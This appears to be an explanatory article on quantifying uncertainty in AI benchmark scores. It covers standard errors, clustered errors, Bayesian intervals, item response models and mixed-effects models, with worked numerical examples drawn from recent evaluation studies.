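# Reporting uncertainty in AI benchmark scores with latent variable models

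## What a benchmark score estimates and where its error comes from

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare them. Each model usually gets a single score, such as 70% correct. That score would be somewhat different with other questions, another run or another grader, so readers need to know how far off it might be. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty with a latent variable model, which uses an AI model's answers to infer a probability distribution over an ability that nobody can observe directly. How much this helps depends on what the score is meant to estimate and which errors affect it.

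Each question, prompt or task in a benchmark is an *item*. Graders usually mark an item 1 for a correct answer (or a safe one, on a safety benchmark) and 0 otherwise. The marks form a *response matrix*, with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. The matrix can be large: *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses data on 4,416 models and 21,176 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The average of a row is that model's accuracy. A *composite score* combines results from several benchmarks into one number, either by averaging or with a statistical model. Both accuracy and composite scores lose a lot of information, since two models at 70% may have failed quite different items.

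Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right. The standard error of a proportion p from n items is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which for p = 0.7 and n = 100 comes to √(0.21/100), or about 0.046. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives the usual 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.61 to 0.79. That is wide. Halving it takes four times as many items.

For a long time most benchmark results came without even this much. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), of Anthropic, complained that the industry put the highest score in bold but seldom tested whether the lead was statistically significant. He proposed printing the standard error in brackets under every score. His argument assumes that the questions in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions, and that the score estimates how the model would do on all of them.

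### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

That supposition is a choice of *estimand*, the quantity a score is supposed to estimate. Someone might instead care only about accuracy on the questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls this *benchmark accuracy* and calls accuracy on the wider domain *generalized accuracy*.

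An example from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much the uncertainty can differ between a fixed set of questions and the wider domain. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Suppose each model would give the same answers on a second run. Then the second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But as an estimate of performance on the wider domain, each count has a standard deviation of about five questions, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better. Wang thinks the fixed set is rarely the right target, except in cases like a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems that somebody wants solved.

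When a model is not perfectly consistent, both estimands have an error bar, but not the same one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They split the variance of the marks into a part between problems, σ_b² (some problems are harder than others), and a part within problems, μ_w (the same model passes a problem on one run and fails it on the next). For N problems with R runs each, the variance of the average score is

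- (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N for accuracy on the wider domain
- μ_w/(NR) for accuracy on the fixed set

The between-problem variance drops out of the second expression because the set of problems is fixed. For the median model in the study, about 74% of the variance was between problems. If the same split holds for the hypothetical model that scores 70% on 100 problems, with five runs per problem, the same 500 graded answers give a standard error of about 0.041 for the wider domain and about 0.010 for the fixed set. The 95% intervals are 0.62 to 0.78 and 0.68 to 0.72, respectively.

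An evaluator who pools all 500 marks and puts n = 500 into the simple formula gets 0.020, which is wrong for either purpose. In Zhou and colleagues' real data, the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

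The wider-domain reading is awkward because hardly any benchmark is a random sample from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues admit that they took the most recent problems instead. The super-population is a useful fiction, and the interval is only as good as the resemblance between the benchmark's questions and those somebody will later care about.

### Five sources of error

Error in a benchmark score comes from the sampling of questions, run-to-run randomness, the choice of prompt and scaffold, imperfect graders, and the choice of benchmarks. If the score is meant to estimate performance on the wider domain and each question gets one run, the simple formula covers both question sampling and run-to-run randomness. This is because a mark of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), regardless of how much of it comes from hard questions and how much from inconsistent answers. The formula doesn't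 account for prompts, scaffolds, graders or the choice of benchmarks. Even for question sampling, it requires independent questions and enough of them.

**Sampling of questions.** Items are not independent when they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences. It adds to the simple variance the product of the two items' deviations from the average score, for every pair of items in the same group. If a model tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together, those products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in many languages, and 1.10 on the reading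 benchmark RACE-H.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a larger effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths question from a template. A small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points on 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points on ten variants from each of ten templates. The simple interval was equally wide in both cases, so in the second it contained the true score in only 51% of draws instead of the intended 95%. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to Miller's correction, raised this to 85%. It was still below 95% because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Grouping mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories, where Qiu found that the repository accounted for only about 3% of the variance. Latent variable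 models have the same problem when related items violate conditional independence, the assumption that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one item doesn't help predict its answer to another.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual interval is unreliable for benchmarks with few items. The 1.96 in that interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. The researchers simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known true accuracies and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. The nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often at smaller sizes. Intervals based on clustered standard errors also contained the true accuracy too rarely on small simulated benchmarks with grouped questions.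 The formula fails most plainly when a model gets every item right or every item wrong. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has p = 1, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain.

Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For smaller benchmarks, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works properly for scores near 0 and 1. For a score of 70 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0.60 to 0.78, so switching to it changes almost nothing. Grouped questions are a much bigger problem with 100 questions.

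A model's benchmark score can change from run to run because language models pick their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, but turning it down to zero does not remove the variation, according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of repeated runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a model at temperature zero scored 0.733 on 15 customer-service tasks and 0.867 on a full rerun with the same configuration, a difference of two tasks.

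Repeating runs only modestly narrows the wider-domain interval. In the LeetCode data, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so averaging over runs removes little error. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Repeating runs helps more when comparing two models on the same questions, because the shared difficulty of the questions largely cancels and run-to-run noise makes up more of the remaining error. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, Wang estimates that comparing question by question and averaging over runs reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

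**Prompt and scaffold.** A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model tools, tracks its progress and turns its text into actions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. One Claude Opus model scored 0.84 under its best scaffold and 0.56 under its worst. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, where papers present gains of 2 to 4 points as progress.

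The gap can be even larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scores 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles when the harness lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes had already tripled an earlier OpenAI model's score on those puzzles.

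Some of this may not be error. A company buying a finished system cares about the model and scaffold together, while a researcher comparing models needs to separate out the scaffold's contribution. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference using a reliability coefficient from 0 to 1, which gives the share of variance in a ranking due to lasting differences. On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the leaderboard includes only two or three scaffolds per benchmark and more tasks don't make up for having so few.

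Many benchmarks have no answer key and use another language model to judge the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, the items accounted for about 80% of the variance.

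Judge error does not shrink as items are added, so an interval based only on the item count narrows around a value that may be wrong. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the simple standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been two to three times as wide. His method measures how much judges disagree, but determining which of them is right requires comparing their verdicts with human labels.

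**Choice of benchmarks.** Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon is 2.5 points ahead on the maths benchmark MATH and about 3 points behind on both HumanEval and MGSM. An equal-weight composite ranks Dreadnought first, but the order flips once MATH has more than about 54% of the weight. Yet in a question-by-question comparison, only the difference on MATH is distinguishable from noise. A standard error calculated within a single benchmark doesn't reflect the choice of benchmarks or their weights. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75.

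### Latent variables, priors and posteriors

Educational testing faced many of these problems long before AI did. A pupil who scores 70% on one exam paper may know more than a pupil who scores 80% on an easier one. Examiners wanted results they could compare across papers, years and groups of pupils, and they wanted to know how precise each result was. Percentages could not provide that. So psychometricians, the statisticians of mental testing, assumed that a pupil's answers depended on an unobserved quantity and used the answers to estimate it.

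Such a quantity, here called *ability*, is a *latent variable*, which nobody observes and a statistical model infers from things people do observe. Truong and Koyejo compare it to temperature. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is only a score, and people trust it as a measurement because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. For exams, item response models supply the corresponding link between ability and the chance of passing each item. The comparison is slightly too favorable to AI benchmarks, because physicists have good independent grounds for believing in temperature, while it is an open question whether a language model has a single reasoning ability. Truong and Koyejo note that the data can make it hard to distinguish latent variable accounts from rival accounts without one.

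Inference about a latent variable is often Bayesian. A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes which values of the unknown are plausible before the data come in. The *posterior* is the distribution after combining the prior with the data. In the simplest case, the unknown is the accuracy itself and the prior is flat, meaning every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After S correct answers out of N, the posterior is then a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. For 70 out of 100, 95% of its probability lies between about 0.60 and 0.78. For 20 out of 20, the range is 0.84 to just under 1, whereas the simple formula gave an interval of zero width. A standard complaint about the method is that the prior influences the result when there are few items. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors for this reason, and point out that a prior that favors some values more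 strongly gives narrower intervals but risks bias if it favors the wrong ones.

A posterior also lets an analyst state the probability that one model is better than another. Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, consider Miller's formulas correct but "very myopic", since established statistical models already handle such data. In their example, three models answer 25 questions about the programming language R, three times each. The conventional analysis gives a p-value of 0.156 for the difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1, while the Bayesian one gives a 92.3% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet is better. The strength of evidence is nearly the same in both, since 1 minus half of 0.156 is 92.2%, but a person choosing between the two models can use the probability directly. Both numbers reflect only the errors that the analyst built into the statistical model. A posterior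 computed from 70 right answers out of 100 leaves out error from the scaffold and the grader, just as the simple formula does.

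## From right and wrong answers to a distribution over ability

The Beta posterior for 70 correct answers out of 100 treats all 100 items alike. An item response model lets them differ by making the chance of passing an item depend on both the item and the AI model's ability, θ.

### The two-parameter logistic model

One such rule is the *two-parameter logistic model* (2PL), which dates from the 1960s and is still widely used in educational testing, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*. Under the 2PL, an AI model with ability θ passes an item with probability

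P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The *difficulty* b is the ability at which the chance of passing is one half. The *discrimination* a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. With a = 1, an AI model one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and one two units above passes it 88% of the time. With a = 2, the chance is 88% at one unit above. The logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P), called the *logit*, equals a(θ − b), so when a = 1, distances on the ability scale are in logits.

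The answers alone don't determine the zero point or the unit of this scale. For example, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any chance of passing. Analysts usually set both by convention, so that abilities in some reference group of AI models have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, compares such a scale to temperature in degrees Celsius. The difference between two abilities can be meaningful, but it makes no sense to call one AI model twice as able as another.

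### From marks to a posterior

Suppose for now that the analyst knows a and b for every item. (In practice they are estimates, and poor ones if few AI models have taken the items.) Let xᵢ be 1 if the AI model passed item i and 0 if it failed. The *likelihood* of an ability θ is the probability that an AI model with that ability would produce exactly these marks:

L(θ) = ∏ Pᵢ^(xᵢ) (1 − Pᵢ)^(1 − xᵢ)

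Each passed item contributes its P to the product, and each failed item contributes 1 − P. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the items are conditionally independent.

For example, an AI model takes a test of three items, each with a = 1, whose difficulties are −1, 0 and 1. It passes the two easier items and fails the hardest. The likelihood of these results is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.27 at θ = 0, 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.32 at θ = 1, and 0.23 at θ = 2. The likelihood is highest near θ = 0.80, which is the *maximum likelihood* estimate.

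To get a posterior, the analyst multiplies the likelihood by a prior. A common choice is the standard normal distribution, which matches the convention for the scale:

p(θ | x) ∝ L(θ) e^(−θ²/2)

The prior means that, before seeing any answers, the analyst expects the AI model to resemble the reference group. With only three items, this expectation affects the estimate more than the answers do. The prior multiplies the likelihood at θ = 1 by 0.61 and leaves the likelihood at θ = 0 unchanged, so 0 becomes more probable than 1, and the peak moves from 0.80 in the likelihood to 0.30 in the posterior. A computer can evaluate the product of the prior and the likelihood at many values of θ and rescale the results to sum to one. Analysts then usually report the distribution's peak (the *mode*) or mean, along with its standard deviation.

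### How much an item contributes

The width of the posterior depends on how quickly the likelihood falls away from its peak. It is easier to work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to θ gives

Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − Pᵢ)

This slope is zero where the AI model's passes, weighted by discrimination, equal the passes that the 2PL predicts for it. So that is where the maximum likelihood estimate lies. Differentiating again removes the marks and leaves −Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). The larger this curvature, the worse the neighbouring values of θ explain the answers. With the sign reversed, it is the *Fisher information*:

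I(θ) = Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

The standard error of θ is approximately 1/√I(θ). A standard normal prior adds 1 to the information, since the second derivative of −θ²/2 is −1.

An item is most informative when the AI model has an even chance of passing it. With a = 1, its information is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the AI model is two logits above the item's difficulty, the chance of passing is 0.881 and the information falls to 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. The information is the same two logits below. At four logits in either direction it is only 0.018, because the result is almost certain in advance. A hundred items at the AI model's own level give a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for a hundred items two logits away. Reaching 0.20 with items two logits away would take about 238 of them.

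The formula for item information squares discrimination, so an item with a = 2 carries up to four times as much information as one with a = 1, but over a narrower range of ability. At an ability two units from the item's difficulty, the information is 0.071 for a = 2 and 0.105 for a = 1. A benchmark of sharply discriminating items can therefore measure some AI models very well and others badly.

### Seventy out of a hundred

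Suppose an AI model passes 70 of 100 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0. Every item has the same P, so the likelihood is highest where P = 0.70, which gives θ = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. The information is 100 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 21, so the standard error is 1/√21 = 0.22.

With the standard normal prior, the posterior has its mode at 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.21. The prior adds roughly as much information as five more items would (1 out of a total of about 22) and pulls the estimate slightly towards 0.

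The interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the mode runs from θ = 0.39 to θ = 1.22. The 2PL formula converts these endpoints to expected accuracies of 0.60 and 0.77 on items of this kind, which are easier to judge. Without the prior, the interval is 0.60 to 0.78, the same as the Wilson interval. So the latent variable model adds almost nothing here except the prior. This is expected because, when items are identical, only the number of passes is informative about ability, and ability is just accuracy on a different scale.

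The prior matters much more when an AI model passes 20 out of 20 such items, because the likelihood keeps rising with θ and has no maximum. The posterior mode is 2.13, which corresponds to an expected accuracy of 0.89. Under a flat prior on accuracy, 0.89 would be near the lower end of the 95% range. The results differ because a standard normal prior on θ is far from flat on the accuracy scale. With b = 0, it puts 95% of its probability on accuracies between 0.12 and 0.88. An analyst who uses this prior for a new AI model that is much stronger than the reference group will tend to underrate that model, although with 70 passes out of 100 the prior lowers the estimate of θ by only 0.04.

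### When the items differ

The latent variable model becomes useful when AI models have taken different items. Suppose a second AI model passes 80 out of 100 items that all have a = 1 and b = −1. Its accuracy is ten points higher than the first one's, but its maximum likelihood ability is lower, at −1 + log(0.80/0.20) = 0.39 compared with 0.85. The standard errors are 0.25 and 0.22, so the gap of 0.46 is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. This is weak evidence that the first AI model is better, despite its lower accuracy.

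The spread of difficulties within a single test also affects the estimate and its standard error. Suppose half of the 100 items have b = −2 and half have b = 2, and the AI model again passes 70. The maximum likelihood estimate is now 1.69, with a standard error of 0.27. The standard error is larger than before because the 50 easy items are nearly four logits below the AI model's estimated ability and contribute only 1.2 of the total 13.4 units of information.

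This wider interval corresponds to an expected accuracy of 0.63 to 0.77 on the same test, which is narrower than the 0.60 to 0.78 for identical items. The simple standard error formula assumes a 70% chance of passing every item. Here the easy items are almost certain passes and the hard ones have slightly less than an even chance, so the total varies less by luck. The narrower interval applies only if the mix of difficulties stays the same, and it has to widen if the next test may contain more hard items.

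### One, two or three parameters

The 2PL sits between a simpler and a richer model. In the table, σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Model | Chance of passing | Assumption about the items | What the estimate of θ depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (1PL, or Rasch) | σ(θ − b) | They differ only in difficulty | The number of passes |
| Two-parameter (2PL) | σ(a(θ − b)) | They also differ in discrimination | The passes weighted by discrimination, Σaᵢxᵢ |
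| Three-parameter (3PL) | c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)) | Even the weakest AI model passes with probability c | The whole pattern of answers |

The last column follows from the log-likelihood. For the 2PL it is

θΣaᵢxᵢ − Σaᵢbᵢxᵢ − Σ log(1 + e^(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

Only the first term contains both θ and the marks, so for a given set of items, the estimate of θ depends on the answers only through Σaᵢxᵢ. Statisticians call such a quantity a *sufficient statistic*. Under the 1PL every a is 1, and the number of passes is sufficient. The weights don't depend on difficulty. On the same test, passing a hard item counts the same as passing an easy one with the same discrimination. Difficulty affects the estimate through the last term, which is the same for everyone who takes the same items.

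Two AI models with equal accuracy can have different abilities. For example, a benchmark might have 100 items of difficulty b = 0, half with discrimination a = 0.5 and half with a = 1.5. One AI model passes 35 items from each half. Another passes 28 of the weakly discriminating items and 42 of the strongly discriminating ones. Both score 70%, but Σaᵢxᵢ is 70 for the first and 77 for the second, and their maximum likelihood abilities are 0.69 and 1.01. The standard errors are 0.20 and 0.23, so the gap is about one standard error of the difference.

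Larger gaps are possible, but they should make an analyst doubt that the 2PL fits. An AI model that passed 45 weakly discriminating items and 25 strongly discriminating ones would also score 70%, with an estimated ability of 0.33. At that ability, the 2PL predicts about 27 passes on the weakly discriminating items. A count of 45 is more than five standard deviations above that prediction, so the 2PL probably does not describe this AI model.

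The 3PL was designed for multiple-choice tests, where a pupil who knows nothing can still guess correctly. With four options, c might be 0.25. If c were 0.25 for the 100 identical items, 70 passes would mean θ = 0.41 instead of 0.85, with a standard error of 0.25. Guessing also makes each mark less informative: at θ = b, an item with a = 1 provides 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25. For AI models, the name "guessing parameter" may be misleading. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), c can also reflect memorised answers, prompt conventions or a habit of favouring certain options. In the paper's comparison, the 3PL consistently beat the 2PL on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, but results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

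The choice between the 1PL and the 2PL is harder. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight, which seems to rule out the 1PL.

But extra parameters that improve the fit on one dataset may not carry over to another. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted all three models to about 100 language models' answers on translated benchmarks. They measured how well the ranking of items agreed across languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance. On the maths benchmark MGSM, agreement under the 2PL was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Estimates from separate halves of the AI models agreed strongly within a language, so noise is probably not the main explanation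 for the low agreement across languages. Translation seems to change how well the items discriminate.

Dhar and colleagues also ranked AI models using only the half of the items that were most informative under each latent variable model, and compared these rankings with those from the full benchmark. For AI models left out of the fitting, the median rank correlation on Global MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam, was 1.00 with items chosen by the 1PL, 0.83 with the 2PL and 0.69 with the 3PL. These figures somewhat overstate the 1PL's advantage, because the full-benchmark rankings were based on plain accuracy, which the 2PL and 3PL are not designed to reproduce. On MGSM, all three correlations were between 0.95 and 0.97.

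A difference in ability also means the same thing on every item under the 1PL, where a lead of one unit multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.7. Under the 2PL, the factor is e^a, which varies from item to item, so the unit of ability depends partly on the convention about its spread. One school of psychometrics therefore prefers to discard items that don't fit the 1PL, while another prefers to keep them and fit the 2PL. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that evaluators can give an AI model the same item many times, estimate its chance of passing directly, and check whether ability and difficulty really combine by subtraction, which testers of humans had to assume.

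### Average accuracy or ability

Ability and average accuracy are therefore different quantities, and an evaluator has to choose between them. Jo and Wilson (2026) focus on this choice in their position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. They argue that a benchmark score is always an inference about capability and so presupposes an account of what capability is. Reporting an average presupposes *classical test theory*, in which a score is a true score plus random error and every question is equally informative. The true score is then average performance over a distribution of questions. In item response theory, θ is defined only as a parameter of a particular statistical model. Jo and Wilson object that evaluators adopt one account without saying so and that readers then misinterpret the results, but they do not claim that either account is correct.

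They tested the accounts on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using eight tasks from two benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and LMEntry. Each question came in 20 wordings. Rankings by accuracy and by ability mostly agreed, but ability separated some models that accuracy could not, and did so with fewer questions. The clearest disagreement was for one Qwen model, which was equally accurate at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category and at spotting sarcasm. Its estimated ability was higher on the word task because those questions were harder. As with the 70% and 80% above, the difference comes from the difficulty of the tests. The experiment does not show two models that answered equally many of the same questions correctly but got different ability estimates.

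The sharper separation is also open to doubt. The method multiplies the information of each question by its number of wordings, as if 20 versions of one question were 20 independent answers. The paper's accuracy intervals avoid this by resampling whole questions, so part of θ's apparent advantage may come from standard errors that are too small. Seven AI models are also very few for estimating item parameters.

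Jo and Wilson's more general point still holds. They also fitted two statistical models that score separate skills. One could attribute failures at recommending films only to poor social reasoning. The other could also attribute them to poor world knowledge, and it gave markedly higher social reasoning scores for the same answers. Wording is a problem for every account, since accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by as much as 15 points. A latent variable model that treats such shifts as random noise will not remove them.

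There is still a good case for using the plain average to rank test-takers. For that purpose, Stanford AIMS Lab is too strict in holding that reporting an average is justified only if the number of passes is a sufficient statistic for θ, which in practice means only if the 1PL fits. In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) point to a 1988 theorem that covers the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL. Among test-takers with a higher total, the probability that θ exceeds any given value is at least as large as among those with a lower total. The total may waste information, but it orders groups of test-takers correctly on average. Chen and colleagues give the related result that the expected total increases with θ. If the 2PL holds and two AI models take the same items, the one with the higher ability also has the higher expected accuracy.

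The plain count can waste only a modest amount of information. In the example with discriminations of 0.5 and 1.5, and for an AI model that scores about 70%, estimating θ from the plain count gives a standard error of about 0.24, compared with 0.22 from the weighted count. The difference is equivalent to discarding 23 of the 100 items, assuming the analyst knows the discriminations exactly. Sijtsma and colleagues simulated the more realistic case, in which the discriminations are estimated. They generated answers from a 2PL, calculated each test-taker's total and estimated θ, and checked which correlated better with the true θ. In many conditions the total did better in most samples, and where it did worse, the difference was small. Its advantage was often larger when the true curves were not logistic. In a reply, *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*,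 McNeish (2024) has no major disagreement with the mathematics but questions whether totals will improve practice in applied research.

Average accuracy also keeps its meaning if the 2PL is wrong. A company that wants to know how often an AI model will handle its customers' requests needs the average over those requests, and has no reason to give more weight to the ones that discriminate well. Jo and Wilson discuss the related objections that benchmarks are engineering tools that should stay simple, and that predicting real outcomes matters more than an interpretable ability. They reply that simple scores are legitimate, but that people reuse them for claims about progress or safety, where the hidden assumptions matter.

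Sijtsma and colleagues limit their defence to tests on which everyone answers the same items. When AI models have all taken the same benchmark in full, the average with a suitable interval is usually enough, and θ is mainly a check on it. An evaluator needs θ or something like it to compare AI models that took different items. The posterior for θ can also be converted from the logit scale into a distribution over expected accuracy on any set of items with known difficulties and discriminations, including items that the AI model never took.

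## Separating variation between questions from variation between runs

The item response models above give each item a fixed difficulty and explain one mark per item. But evaluators often run each item several times, and they usually care about items outside the benchmark. A *mixed-effects* logistic model, also called a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), can handle both because it treats items as draws from a population and estimates how much they vary.

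### A model effect plus an item effect

In its simplest form, the log-odds that AI model m passes item i are

log(P/(1 − P)) = μ + u_m + v_i

Here μ is the overall average, u_m is how far the AI model is above or below that average, and v_i is how easy the item is. The item effects are *random*, meaning the analyst assumes they come from a distribution, usually a normal one with mean 0, and estimates its spread. The AI models can have random effects too, but an analyst who cares only about a few particular AI models may prefer *fixed* effects, which assume no such distribution.

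If we write θ for μ + u_m and b for −v_i, the right-hand side becomes θ − b, so this is the one-parameter item response model. If the analyst rescales ability to have a standard deviation of 1, every item has the same discrimination, equal to the standard deviation of u. The mixed model adds a distribution of difficulties, which lets it predict performance on new items. For example, suppose θ = 1 and item difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 logits. The AI model then passes an item of average difficulty 73% of the time, but its average accuracy over all items in the population is only about 65%. Very hard items lower the average more than very easy ones raise it, because the chance of passing an item of average difficulty is already high.

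Analysts can add effects to the right-hand side, such as one for each domain or each prompt wording. They need a separate effect for each run only if something shifts the whole run, such as a change in the server's configuration. The model already includes the ordinary randomness of individual answers because P is a probability.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a random effect for each prompt because the same prompts recur across runs, modalities and search settings. Without it, the analysis would treat repeated answers to one prompt as independent evidence.

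Messing treats different prompt wordings as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing, which requires the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method.

Like the 1PL, the simple model assumes that all items have equal discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this assumption and rejected it. We can absorb some of the misfit by adding a *model-by-item interaction*, which gives each AI model its own deviation on each item. The interaction also allows for an AI model being good at one item for reasons unrelated to its general ability.

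### What repeated runs can and cannot narrow

Suppose an AI model has a 90% chance of passing three-quarters of the items in some domain and a 10% chance of passing the rest. Its expected accuracy is 0.70. The variance of a single mark on a randomly chosen item is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and it splits into two parts:

- σ²_item, the variance of the chances of passing across items, is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.12.
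- σ²_run, the average variance of repeated answers to one item, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

Wang calls these the data variance and the prediction variance. With n items and k runs of each, the formula from the LeetCode study gives the average score, as an estimate for the wider domain, a variance of

σ²_item/n + σ²_run/(nk)

More runs reduce only the second term, which is the entire variance for the fixed set.

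| Items (n) | Runs per item (k) | Graded answers | Standard error, wider domain | Standard error, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

Going from five runs to twenty on the same 100 items quadruples the number of answers but barely reduces the error for the wider domain, which cannot fall below √(0.12/100), or 0.035, however many runs are added. Collecting one answer to each of 500 items, instead of five answers to each of 100, nearly halves the error.

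New items are not free, though. If writing and checking an item costs as much as c runs, the cheapest way to reach a given precision for the wider domain is to use

k = √(c σ²_run/σ²_item)

runs per item. In this example, with c = 12, that is three runs. If the items come for free, one run each is best.

Repeated runs also let an analyst estimate the two variances separately. With one run per item from a single AI model, the analyst sees only their total, 0.21. With five runs per item, the variation among each item's marks gives an estimate of σ²_run. The variance of the item averages is 0.12 + 0.09/5 = 0.138, because some run-to-run noise remains in each average. The analyst has to subtract this remaining 0.09/5 to get the variance between questions, 0.12.

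The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues fit mixed models with effects for tasks, AI models and scaffolds, plus their interactions. The error in a ranking of AI models on one benchmark then has the variance

σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a)

where n_i is the number of tasks and n_a the number of scaffolds. The first variance describes how much AI models differ in which tasks suit them, the second how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and the third is what remains. Adding tasks leaves σ²_MA/n_a untouched, which is why more tasks helped so little on leaderboards with two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds would agree about the ranking of AI models on the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks.

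Few agent leaderboards repeat the same task with the same AI model and scaffold, so this analysis fixes the remaining variance on the log-odds scale at π²/3 (about 3.29), the variance of the standard logistic distribution. The analysis cannot distinguish a failure caused by bad luck from one that would occur every time that model and scaffold attempted the task.

### NIST's comparison of intervals

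The NIST report by Keller and colleagues tests GLMMs on simulated data and on the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (a set of hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It estimates two quantities for each model. Benchmark accuracy is the model's chance of answering correctly, averaged over the benchmark's fixed questions, and generalized accuracy is its expected chance over the wider domain.

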